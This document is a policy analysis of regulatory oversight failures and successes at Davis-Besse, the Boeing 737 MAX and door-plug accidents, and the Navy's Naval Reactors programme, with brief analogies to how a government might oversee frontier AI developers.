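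The staff had also estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of coolant, and they used FirstEnergy's estimate that 1 in 370 such accidents would damage the core. Together these give a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 a year, or 5.4 × 10⁻⁵. The NRC put the added risk for the seven weeks at about 1 in 200,000, although seven weeks at that annual rate comes to about 1 in 140,000. Under the guidance it had borrowed, the agency would not normally approve a change that added more than 10⁻⁵ a year, and the annual estimate was over five times that limit. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary, and that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants.

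Staff disagreed on how much the estimate mattered. One official wanted the plant shut because the data were too poor to support a good estimate, others relied on the estimate to accept the February date, and another ignored it. GAO's consultants, three engineering professors, said the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion of the reactor head.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC could properly consider cost, because reducing unnecessary burdens on companies was one of its official goals, as it is again under the 2025 executive order. But the inspector general objected that the delay defeated the purpose of the December 2001 deadline, which was to get vulnerable plants inspected promptly.

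NRC chairman Meserve (2003) rejected this finding on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He replied that the agency considers cost only once it is satisfied about safety, and that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern that ruled out running the reactor until February. The August request had always allowed owners to justify a later date. The cracks inspectors eventually found were within the range the staff had predicted, and the staff had not known about the corrosion. Meserve called judging the staff by what came to light later "Monday-morning quarterbacking."

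That defence is fair to the engineers who assessed the cracks, but it is less convincing for the agency as a whole, which already had evidence from the clogged filters that steel was rusting somewhere in the building. GAO's consultants found a serious lack of communication about the leaks between headquarters, the regional office and the residents. FirstEnergy also left the video of heavy red-brown deposits near the centre of the head out of its presentations, which included still pictures of clean nozzles. One former manager said the company did tell the NRC that some deposits remained.

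GAO could not determine whether cost decided the matter, because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision. The NRC did not send FirstEnergy its reasons until a year later, and Meserve conceded that the staff should have written them down sooner. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, from the anti-nuclear group NIRS, argued that the agency had given more thought to the order than to the compromise that replaced it. The documents give this some support, since the draft order explained its grounds in detail and the letter accepting the delay did not.

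The inspector general also found that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. GAO called this a Catch-22, because only a shutdown would let anyone examine the nozzles for that proof. Meserve denied that the agency applied such a standard and said it would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. But in 28 years the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep on duty. An AI regulator could face a similar problem if it needed proof of a dangerous capability before it could delay a model's release, but the tests that might provide that proof took longer than the developer would wait.

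### How close the plant came, and what changed

In May 2004 the NRC published a preliminary estimate that the reactor head, in its condition on February 16, 2002, would have lasted another 2 to 13 months, though the agency warned that it knew little about how fast the lining would crack. At the low end, the head would have failed in mid-April, about two weeks after the shutdown date FirstEnergy had first wanted.

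A burst lining would not have melted the core unless emergency cooling also failed. FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 suggests a cooling failure was unlikely, but much depended on operators setting up the pumps correctly under pressure. GAO's consultants thought the risk during the extra seven weeks was probably unacceptable. They added that a calculation including the corrosion would have clearly favoured a prompt shutdown. More than two years later, the NRC had not been able to give them such a calculation.

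The plant stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy replaced the reactor head and the plant's managers, and had spent about $640 million by the time the NRC let the plant restart in March 2004. That was more than 5,000 times the NRC's largest possible fine at the time, $120,000 per violation per day. For about a decade, mainly to save money, FirstEnergy had put off a modification that would have made the old head easier to inspect. GAO's review did not assess FirstEnergy's conduct because the Justice Department and NRC investigators were examining what the company had known at the time of the review.

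The NRC accepted 49 of its task force's 51 recommendations. From February 2003 it made companies examine their reactor heads more thoroughly. It trained inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion, and told them to review every problem report at a plant and look back five years for recurring faults. GAO expected the new work to take at least 200 hours per reactor each year. The NRC had closed the office responsible for passing on lessons from other plants in 1999, and it now reorganised how it did this.

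The NRC rejected two of GAO's proposals: to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions and to measure safety culture at each plant. It said its existing guidance was sufficient and that judging how a company organises itself came too close to managing it. Yet before letting Davis-Besse restart, the NRC had insisted that the plant improve its safety culture and had required annual independent assessments of that culture for five years.

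The 2026 cuts reverse part of this response. The task force had criticised a gap of about two and a half years between NRC inspections of how Davis-Besse fixed its own problems. The NRC now plans to carry out those team inspections every three years.

### Residents and the alternatives

Davis-Besse is strong evidence that putting inspectors on site is not enough. The residents could go almost anywhere in the plant and read its records, but nobody had taught them what red-brown deposits might mean. They also had thousands of other problem reports to review each year. Even if they had recognised the danger, they would have had to persuade their superiors to shut the reactor.

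Visiting inspectors did no better. Specialists examined parts of the reactor head during the refuelling outages of 1998 and 2000. The 2000 examination took place in the same week that the company filmed the deposits. Neither inspector remembered seeing boric acid. If visitors had replaced the residents, fewer people would have been able to notice the clogged filters, and there is little reason to expect that the visitors would have understood their significance.

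A rule requiring someone to inspect the nozzles directly would probably have worked better. France took cracked nozzles more seriously than the United States did, and required plants to remove the insulation and examine the nozzles in detail at every refuelling. American rules let companies leave the insulation on and check by eye for leaks around it. The equivalent for AI would be a set of tests that developers must run at fixed points in training, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Embedded evaluators could then spend more time on risks the tests do not cover.

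One well-known miss is also weak evidence of how often residents succeed. In December 1998 workers at Davis-Besse planned to repair a leaking valve without removing its insulation to check for corrosion. An NRC inspector questioned the plan, so they took the insulation off and found a second leak, which ran three-quarters of the way around a joint. In its inspection report, the NRC praised the company for its efforts and left the inspector's part out of the summary. Anyone who counted the residents' successes from such summaries would have missed this one.

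## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 2024 door plug accident

The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse were independent of the plant but did not understand the deposits they saw. Boeing's unit members, by contrast, were employees of the company. Some of them asked the right questions about new flight-control software on the 737 MAX, but they asked other Boeing employees, and nobody told the FAA. The software later played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

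In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because someone in Boeing's factory had left out its bolts. This accident involved a different kind of oversight from the earlier MAX crashes, because the FAA's own inspectors were responsible for checking the factory on the public's behalf.

### How the software worked

Boeing decided in 2011 to update the 737, a 1960s design, because Airbus had a more fuel-efficient rival on the way and Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft. The update needed larger engines, but the 737 sits low. The previous version's engines had only 17 inches of ground clearance, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing therefore mounted the new engines in a different position, which made the nose tend to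 rise too far in some manoeuvres. This can cause an aircraft to stall, meaning its wings lose lift.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this tendency by automatically tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It activated based on readings from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down during a normal climb.

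Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 the MAX programme's managers extended it to low speeds to meet the FAA's requirements for how an aircraft behaves near a stall, and the limit rose to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and its movements added up if the pilots had not fully reversed one before the next began. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if part of the system failed.

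The design relied on pilots to notice and correct a malfunction, and FAA guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. In November 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, alongside a typical reaction time of about four seconds. Even if four seconds is typical, a safe design also has to protect passengers whose pilots are slower. An airline crew would probably have several alarms to deal with at once.

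Boeing had a strong financial reason not to give pilots more training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

### Two crashes in five months

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention this step in the maintenance log.

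On October 29, 2018, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with unwanted stabiliser movement, but let the MAX keep flying.

On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times and the aircraft crashed within six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The MAX did not fly passengers again for 20 months.

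Aircraft makers know that sensors sometimes fail, and one failed sensor should not be enough to bring down an airliner. Some people still blamed the airlines. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and better maintenance might have prevented the first crash. Another Lion Air crew had just survived the same fault, but that crew had a third pilot to help. The two pilots of flight 610 each had more than 4,000 hours of experience on 737s, but Boeing had taken MCAS out of the manual they used.

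### What unit members knew and the FAA did not

The House committee's staff obtained about 600,000 pages of records, including internal Boeing emails. They make it possible to compare what Boeing knew with what reached the FAA:

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS; at least four unit members later know of this | No evidence that anyone at Boeing passed it on |
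| June 2013 | Employees plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older system, and a unit member agrees | Officials receive information about MCAS, some of which describes it as new |
| December 2015 | A unit member asks whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | Boeing does not report the question |
| March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful version | Some FAA test pilots know, but the offices responsible for pilot training and for overseeing Boeing's unit do not |
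| June 2016 | After a test flight, a unit member questions repeated activation and the effect of faulty sensor readings | Boeing does not report the concerns |
| August 2017 | Boeing finds that a sensor warning does not work on most MAX aircraft, and a unit member accepts a plan to fix it in 2020 | Boeing does not acknowledge the fault until after the Lion Air crash |

The 2013 plan matters most for delegation, because the FAA relies on a company's descriptions when it decides what to delegate. In its notes from the meeting, Boeing warned of "a greater certification and training impact" if it emphasised that MCAS was new. The House committee accepted that calling MCAS an addition to the older system was technically accurate, but the description could still make a powerful new function look routine. An AI developer could similarly present a model with new abilities as a minor update to one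 that evaluators had already tested.

The people who raised concerns in 2016 seem to have received confident answers from colleagues. One asked about faulty readings, and a colleague gave an assurance that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor failed. Both crashes later showed that this was wrong. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. The answer was that it probably wasn't, although a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning that the stabiliser would end up far from where it should be. These exchanges contain no threats, but no rule required the people who raised concerns to seek a second opinion from the FAA.

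The committee acknowledged that, in some cases, unit members broke no regulation by staying silent. Boeing also told the committee that the company had no duty to share the document containing the 10-second result. A duty to report only violations leaves out the most useful kind of warning, which is evidence that an important assumption may be false. Rules for embedded AI evaluators could require them to report any test result that contradicts the developer's case for safety, even if the developer has broken no rule.

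Boeing's engineers also had a harder time talking to the FAA. Under the older system of individual designees, engineers dealt regularly with an FAA contact. After Boeing received its ODA, managers and advisers stood between unit members and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce how many questions the agency had to answer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that this hindered the free exchange of concerns. The 2020 Act addresses this problem by banning the obstruction of such conversations.

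People who had no conflict of interest also failed to pass on information. Hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, Mark Forkner, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. Some FAA test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the agency's other offices.

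Not all of Boeing's senior engineers understood MCAS either. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that the system used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had responded so slowly. An overseer with Teal's access could also have missed these facts unless told which test records to read.

### An FAA office of 45 people

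Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 members. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers, according to figures the House committee took from the Joint Authorities Technical Review. That is more than 60 unit members for every FAA engineer in the office. The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 employees in the office.

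These engineers also had their own certification work, because the FAA had kept some findings for itself. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, some of them new to the work. A small office can oversee a large unit if most of the work is familiar and it concentrates on the few difficult questions, but the FAA delegated many of those to Boeing too.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept some documents, including those on the safety of MCAS, and later handed them over to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers that it would never have to delegate work because of a shortage. An understaffed office may delegate a task because nobody has time to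 do it, when the reason should be that the risk is low.

### What three investigations blamed

The FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review in 2019. Its 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, and its chairman was Christopher Hart, a former head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The FAA's representatives had not worked on the MAX. The House committee began its own investigation in March 2019, within days of the second crash, and its Democratic staff published their final report in September 2020. In February 2021 the Office of Inspector General, which audits the Department of Transportation, published *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*.

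| Question | Joint Authorities Technical Review | House committee | Inspector General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was delegation to blame? | Its extent does not by itself make aircraft unsafe, if the FAA stays closely involved | Yes, the FAA delegated too much, and unit members had a conflict of interest | The FAA managed delegation poorly and might still miss serious risks |
| Was fragmented information to blame? | Yes, Boeing's documents never presented MCAS as a complete system | Yes, but Boeing also withheld important facts | Yes, gaps in FAA guidance led to a misunderstanding of MCAS |
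| Was pressure to blame? | It noted signs of undue pressure on unit members | Yes, on unit members and also on the FAA, whose managers favoured Boeing | It acknowledged FAA steps to deal with pressure at Boeing's unit |

All three agreed that the FAA did not understand MCAS well enough to judge it, and that following the rules had not been enough. The auditors found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. Hart's team also found that the two had followed the process for changing an existing design, but questioned how they had applied some individual rules. That process allowed Boeing to focus on the parts it had changed, so nobody had to examine how all the changes worked together.

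The investigators differed most over delegation itself. Hart's team took no position on whether the ODA programme was desirable in general and pointed out that most aviation authorities delegate. The House committee thought the structure made failure more likely, because the people meant to oversee Boeing for the FAA depended on Boeing for pay and promotion. It described the result as regulatory capture.

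Fragmented information is the best-supported explanation, since the FAA's own test pilots also failed to pass on what they knew. But some of the fragmentation was deliberate, because Boeing employees chose a description of MCAS that they expected to reduce scrutiny, and a unit member approved it. This is direct evidence of a conflict of interest, even though nobody had to threaten the unit member. The evidence that pressure caused the MCAS failures is weaker. In a 2016 Boeing survey, many unit members reported undue pressure, but a survey cannot show that pressure kept someone silent about a particular sensor.

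Returning every decision to the government would not have removed Boeing's influence. Boeing had stopped fitting some of the copper foil that protected the 787's fuel tanks from lightning, and had built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA approved the change. On February 22, 2019, the FAA office overseeing Boeing rejected the change. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. Ali Bahrami, then the agency's top safety official, said Boeing had taken a financial risk by building the wings early, since it could not deliver them without approval. Another FAA official thought Boeing had built them early to make refusal more expensive. A regulator could face similar pressure to approve an AI model if the developer had already spent heavily on training it.

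### Replies and the criminal case

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress in October 2019 that the company had left MCAS out of the training material to avoid giving pilots more detail than was useful. John Hamilton, another senior Boeing official, said at the same hearing that the company now understood pilots wanted more information and would add it. Boeing also changed MCAS to compare both sensors. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, Boeing disputed the significance of the 2013 meeting, saying that the employees had agreed to keep using the name MCAS, though the minutes show that they agreed to use it inside the company.

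The FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, conceded in May 2019 that MCAS should have been treated as a safety-critical system, which would have brought it closer scrutiny. The agency accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations in 2021 and said it had already made substantial progress on reforms, according to Shepardson (2021) of Reuters. But the auditors believed the agency needed to go beyond the changes it had already made, Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

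The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA office that set training requirements for the MAX. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, and the department deferred the prosecution. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud in March 2022. In 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company offered to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the terms. The two sides then made a new agreement worth about $1.1 billion that required no guilty plea. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, though he disagreed with the department that dismissal served the public interest.

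The case therefore ended with neither the company nor Forkner convicted. It concerned what Boeing's pilots told the FAA about training, so it did not test whether unit members had failed in their duties.

### The missing bolts

Some versions of the 737 MAX have an opening for an extra exit. When an airline doesn't need the exit, Boeing fills the opening with a panel called a door plug. On January 5, 2024, a plug blew off Alaska Airlines flight 1282 at about 16,000 feet, six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, as CBS News reported. Eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

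Four bolts should have held the plug in place. Boeing workers had removed them to make repairs, and nobody put them back, according to Fox Business' *NTSB blames Boeing, FAA in terrifying Alaska Airlines door blowout*. The plug then gradually shifted until it came loose. Investigators never found the bolts or learned who had refitted the plug. They said even one bolt could have prevented the accident, according to Michigan Public (2025).

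Boeing's procedures required workers to record the removal of a part like the door plug, so that others would know to check it afterwards. There was no record of this removal, and later crews overlooked the missing bolts. An inspector sampling Boeing's removal records would have missed the problem too. Finding it would have required watching the work or comparing the aircraft with the paperwork, as NRC residents do when they check valves against a plant's records.

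The NTSB blamed the door plug blowout on Boeing's failure to adequately train, guide and supervise its factory workers. It also found that the FAA had not made Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" failures in the way it handled removed parts, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). AVweb's *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door Plug Final Report* says the final report listed the FAA's weak inspections and audits as a contributing factor. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

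The NTSB described Boeing's poor record-keeping as a known issue, so the FAA's failure may have resembled the OCC's failure to follow up its 2010 demand at JPMorgan. Inspectors can record the same fault repeatedly without making the company change its practices.

The door plug accident tests factory oversight because the approved design was sound and Boeing built an aircraft that did not match it. Four bolts were missing, and delegating less design work would not have put them back. The FAA itself had issued the airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft since 2019, so a government employee gave this one its final approval before delivery. By then the interior wall of the cabin would have hidden the plug. A final check by an independent inspector is of limited use when the fault is out of sight and the company has no record of the work.

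The FAA responded that it had "fundamentally changed" its oversight of Boeing and now met with the company weekly to review its progress, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Boeing said that it regretted the accident and was continuing to improve safety and quality. Many of the NTSB's recommendations repeated ones from the inspector general's 2024 report that the FAA was already carrying out.

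### Aviation's safety record under delegation

These accidents followed a long period in which flying became much safer. Deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95 percent in the two decades before 2018, according to FAA figures. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Hart wrote in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's covering letter that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years.

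The FAA delegated certification work throughout this period. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. This record makes it hard to argue that a company's employees can never be trusted to certify its products. But it does not show that delegation made flying safer, because engines, pilot training and air traffic control also improved.

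The American figures also leave out the 346 people who died in the two MAX crashes, because foreign airlines operated both flights. In May 2019, Elwell told an international audience that US aviation had had one fatality in 10 years. By then the FAA had grounded the MAX, an American aircraft it had certified two years earlier.

Much of the record also predates the current system. Boeing received its ODA only in 2009, and many of the aircraft that flew safely over the next decade had designs the FAA had approved earlier. The House committee noted that the FAA had grounded two Boeing models developed under the ODA programme, the 787 and the MAX. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the committee accepted that delegation did not explain every problem with them.

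The 787's batteries are a clearer example of the harm delegation can cause, because the FAA had the necessary expertise but left the decision to Boeing anyway. During certification, an FAA engineer proposed putting the lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who testified to Congress, FAA managers did not support the idea and let Boeing's unit decide, and the unit approved the batteries without a container. Two batteries failed in January 2013, one of them causing a fire on an aircraft in Boston. The FAA grounded the 787 and then required a container.

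Delegation worked worst for MCAS and the batteries, which were new and whose risks depended on assumptions that the FAA needed to challenge. Much of the work at frontier AI developers is just as new, and they have no comparable safety record to support a request for delegated authority. A new AI regulator with too few experts might still be tempted to delegate widely, but it would then depend on the developers to identify the decisions it should have kept.

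## Naval Reactors, a secret programme studied by outside agencies

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers and left most of the 737 MAX's certification tasks to the company. According to NASA (2003), Naval Reactors, the US Navy's reactor office, had about 300 engineers at its headquarters in 2003 and was responsible for 103 reactors. Naval Reactors writes the technical requirements, approves the designs and inspects the work, so it depends far less on a manufacturer to point out which decisions matter.

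Naval Reactors has never had a reactor accident. But it owns the technology it oversees, serves a single customer and keeps most of its technical requirements secret, so it is hard to tell how much of that record is due to its oversight.

### One office from design to disposal

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the programme in 1948 and ran it for 34 years. The day after he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which preserved the programme's structure, according to *History of Naval Reactors*, a page on the alumni website NR-HA. The order makes one director responsible for research, design, construction, testing, operating procedures, refuelling and disposal. The director also oversees training, and sets and enforces the safety standards. By contrast, Congress separated the promotion of civilian reactors from their regulation in 1974.

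The director serves an eight-year term, reports to both the Chief of Naval Operations and the Department of Energy, and has direct access to the Secretaries of the Navy and Energy. The two Secretaries can end the term early only if both agree. A Navy leader who wants a submarine back at sea therefore cannot remove an obstructive director without the Energy Secretary's consent. A president could still press both Secretaries to remove the director. Congress has kept the order in force "until changed by law", most recently in December 2025, in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025).

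In 2003 about 240 people worked in field offices, including about 70 at each of the programme's two laboratories, 6 to 20 at each of six shipyards, and others at training sites. These offices count as part of headquarters. At shipyards and training reactors, their staff watch work on any of the three daily shifts, usually unannounced, and can stop an unsafe operation themselves, whereas an NRC resident reports the problem to the operators and NRC managers. For routine faults, the field office files a deficiency report, and the manager in charge of the work has a week to propose a correction.

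The head of each field office writes to the director every two weeks and talks to the director privately at least as often. Many field office heads came from headquarters and later return there to fill its most senior posts. Their careers depend more on the director's opinion than on the shipyard's, which should make the shipyard less able to capture them. This dependence does nothing to stop them from sharing Naval Reactors' own blind spots.

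### Interviews, dissents and small faults

Three senior staff and then the director interview every candidate for an engineering post at headquarters. The director also interviews every officer who applies to operate a reactor. New headquarters engineers commit to five years and spend six months at a reactor engineering school. Operators train for more than a year before they qualify, and most must requalify every two years. Once a year, a board of four to seven people spends two or three days examining a ship's engineering department, including how it handles simulated emergencies. The board reports to the ship's superiors and to Naval Reactors.

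Technical decisions go through a slow, written process. If a laboratory wants to change a valve, for example, its engineers must reach their own recommendation without first asking whether headquarters would agree. They must also record any dissent and explain why they did not follow it. A headquarters engineer then drafts a reply and sends it to every section the change affects. The director gets a copy on pink paper and can put the reply on hold.

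Each reviewing engineer has to be satisfied with the whole change, not just the part in their own speciality. If the engineers and their managers cannot agree, those who object write a dissent, and the director hears both sides. At Boeing, an engineer raised a question about repeated MCAS activation with a colleague, and it went no further. The Navy's process makes it harder for a disagreement to stay between two people, though it would not guarantee the right answer.

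The same process controls departures from specifications. Naval Reactors tries to set requirements that people can meet and keeps exceptions to a minimum. A project officer cannot approve an exception without the technical sections. The Space Shuttle programme, by contrast, often set requirements that its designers knew they might not meet, and the programme manager, who was also responsible for cost and schedule, signed waivers.

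A ship's captain or the head of a facility must write to the programme's director about any serious incident, but staff also record and analyse near misses and minor deficiencies. NASA describes a review in which GAO read more than 1,700 of about 12,000 event reports from nine land-based reactors. Typical entries were blown fuses, loose wires and mistakes during training. In 2026, by contrast, the NRC and the bank regulators told their staff to record fewer minor problems. Naval Reactors can track problems this small partly because it has several engineers for each reactor.

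### What the outside studies could see

GAO's review lasted 14 months and ended in 1991. Its auditors had free access to staff, sites and records, and looked at 919 audits that field offices had carried out at the laboratories over three years. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991) reported that the laboratories fully complied with standards for radioactive releases, and found no evidence that any worker had exceeded the annual radiation limit. GAO told Congress it had found no significant deficiencies.

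This is the best outside evidence about the programme, because GAO saw the underlying records and had no stake in the result. But it is 35 years old and covers laboratories and training reactors on land, where conditions differ from those on a submarine at sea. The testimony was also a response to allegations, which NR-HA says concerned radiation exposure, reactor safety, asbestos and waste. GAO (1980) had earlier examined 17 allegations from two former instructors at a naval training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut, including leaking valves and frequent malfunctions that forced shutdowns. Outside scrutiny that depends on insiders speaking up will miss problems that insiders accept as normal.

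NASA began its study in August 2002 to find Navy practices it could adopt. Its team held five sessions with Naval Reactors, scheduled for about 26 hours in all. Two were for introductions and planning, one was a training seminar on the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, and two were classified discussions of how the programme works. None was an inspection of a shipyard or a reactor. A Naval Reactors official signed the report to confirm its factual sections. The report describes in detail how the programme is supposed to work, but gives little independent evidence of how often people follow the procedures.

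The Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied Naval Reactors after the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003. Foam from the shuttle's fuel tank had struck its wing, and NASA managers had grown used to such strikes over 22 years. In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the board compared NASA with three organisations that had largely avoided accidents. It credited Naval Reactors' success to features such as rapid communication of problems, written recommendations and an insistence on hearing minority opinions.

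The board chose its examples for their success, so it could not show that these habits caused that success. An organisation with the same habits and a bad record would not have been in the comparison. The board's executive secretary had also worked at Naval Reactors headquarters from 1969 to 2002, and NR-HA names five more people from the programme on its analysis and support team. They could explain a closed organisation to outsiders, but were unlikely to be its harshest critics.

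The two 2003 studies also described the programme's independence differently. The board praised Naval Reactors for separating technical authority from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and wanted NASA to do the same. NASA's team thought Naval Reactors was organised more like the shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for preventing submarine flooding. Both Naval Reactors and the shuttle programme settled most disputes within their own chain of command, whereas submarine programme managers needed the agreement of an outside technical authority.

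An engineer at Naval Reactors can block a project officer, but both work for the same director. The programme's reactor safety section has no special veto, and its head is one of about 25 headquarters managers who report to the director. Nobody else in the programme can overrule the director's mistakes. An AI company has a similar structure if its safety team can object to a release but its chief executive makes the final decision, and how well that structure works depends on the chief executive's judgment.

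### A record without a reactor accident

By December 2024 the programme had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years, the total years of operation across all its reactors, and was running 97 reactors (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). By April 2026 its ships had travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power (American Nuclear Society, *Access anywhere, anytime*, 2026).

The record counts only reactor accidents, so it leaves out the loss of two nuclear-powered submarines, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968, with everyone aboard. The Navy created SUBSAFE two months after it lost the Thresher. The record also excludes the thousands of lesser events in the programme's files.

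Even 7,600 reactor-years provide limited evidence about very rare accidents. If every reactor had a 1 in 2,500 chance of an accident each year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. That risk is about four times the added core damage frequency at which a civilian plant receives a Red finding. Naval reactors may be much safer than this, but the record alone cannot show it. The record also cannot show that the Navy's oversight is better than the NRC's, because the difference between no naval accidents and a handful of civilian ones could come from luck or from differences between the reactors.

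NASA noted that naval reactors differ in having large safety margins and giving operators a long time to respond, so a failure is unlikely to cause major damage quickly. Operators also spend two or three years living beside the reactor they run, which gives them a strong personal interest in its condition.

Most of the published evidence comes from the programme itself. In May 2026 it issued its annual reports on radioactive waste, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), and on workers' radiation exposure, *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026). Members of the programme wrote both reports, which name its director as the approving official. That does not make the figures wrong, but people would obviously question a company that published only its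 own safety data.

### Who checks a secret programme

Some outside agencies have examined the programme despite its secrecy. The NRC and its expert advisory committee review each new class of naval reactor, and NASA's team held classified discussions. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General later audited the programme's sites in *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities* (2016). People with security clearances can examine sensitive work without publishing its details.

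The outside reviewers have little power, however. The NRC advises on naval designs but does not license them. The U.S. Code's *Restriction on licensing requirement for certain defense activities and facilities* (2025) forbids spending federal money on NRC licensing of any Energy Department defence facility. A Department of Energy (2025) nuclear standard lets the director of Naval Reactors apply it "as deemed appropriate". An outside reviewer who finds a weakness has to persuade the director to act, or else persuade the Secretaries or Congress to intervene. The public usually cannot judge whether the reviewer was right, and redaction creates the same problem in AI evaluations.

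NASA's team also described an "independence dilemma", in which people who are more independent of a programme usually know less about its current work. A field representative who sees a shipyard every day is independent of the shipyard but works for Naval Reactors. GAO is independent of both, but its auditors visit only occasionally and have to learn the subject. Giving more outsiders security clearances would help only if they also had time to become experts.

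The programme's internal checks can miss exam cheating. In 2014 the Navy investigated sailors at a reactor training site for cheating on qualification exams. Admiral John Richardson, then the director, said that less than one percent of the programme's 16,000 sailors (fewer than 160 people) were involved and that none were students, according to LexLeader's *Morning Coffee*.

The cheating matters because Naval Reactors relies heavily on exams to establish that its staff understand the reactors. If staff share answers, headquarters receives good scores that are weak evidence of that understanding. The programme's selective recruitment and emphasis on personal responsibility did not prevent the cheating. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's training records or test scores would also need to question staff and repeat some tests itself to check that the results were real.

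### What could move to a private company

Some of Naval Reactors' methods require only money and legal authority. Others work because the government owns the reactors and decides when it needs them.

| Feature of Naval Reactors | Could a government overseer have it at a private AI developer? |
|---|---|
| Engineers who can challenge a design | Yes, if the government can recruit, train and keep them |
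| On-site staff who report straight to the head of the agency | Yes |
| Staff with clearance to see secret work | Yes, with legal access and rules to protect trade secrets |
| Written dissent and reports of small problems | Partly; a law could require the records, but the company's managers would decide most disputes |
| Power to stop unsafe work | Partly; a law could grant it, but the company could challenge its use |
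| Central approval of departures from requirements | Partly; the regulator would first need requirements precise enough to enforce |
| Control of schedules, budgets and contractors' pay | No, short of ownership or a government contract |

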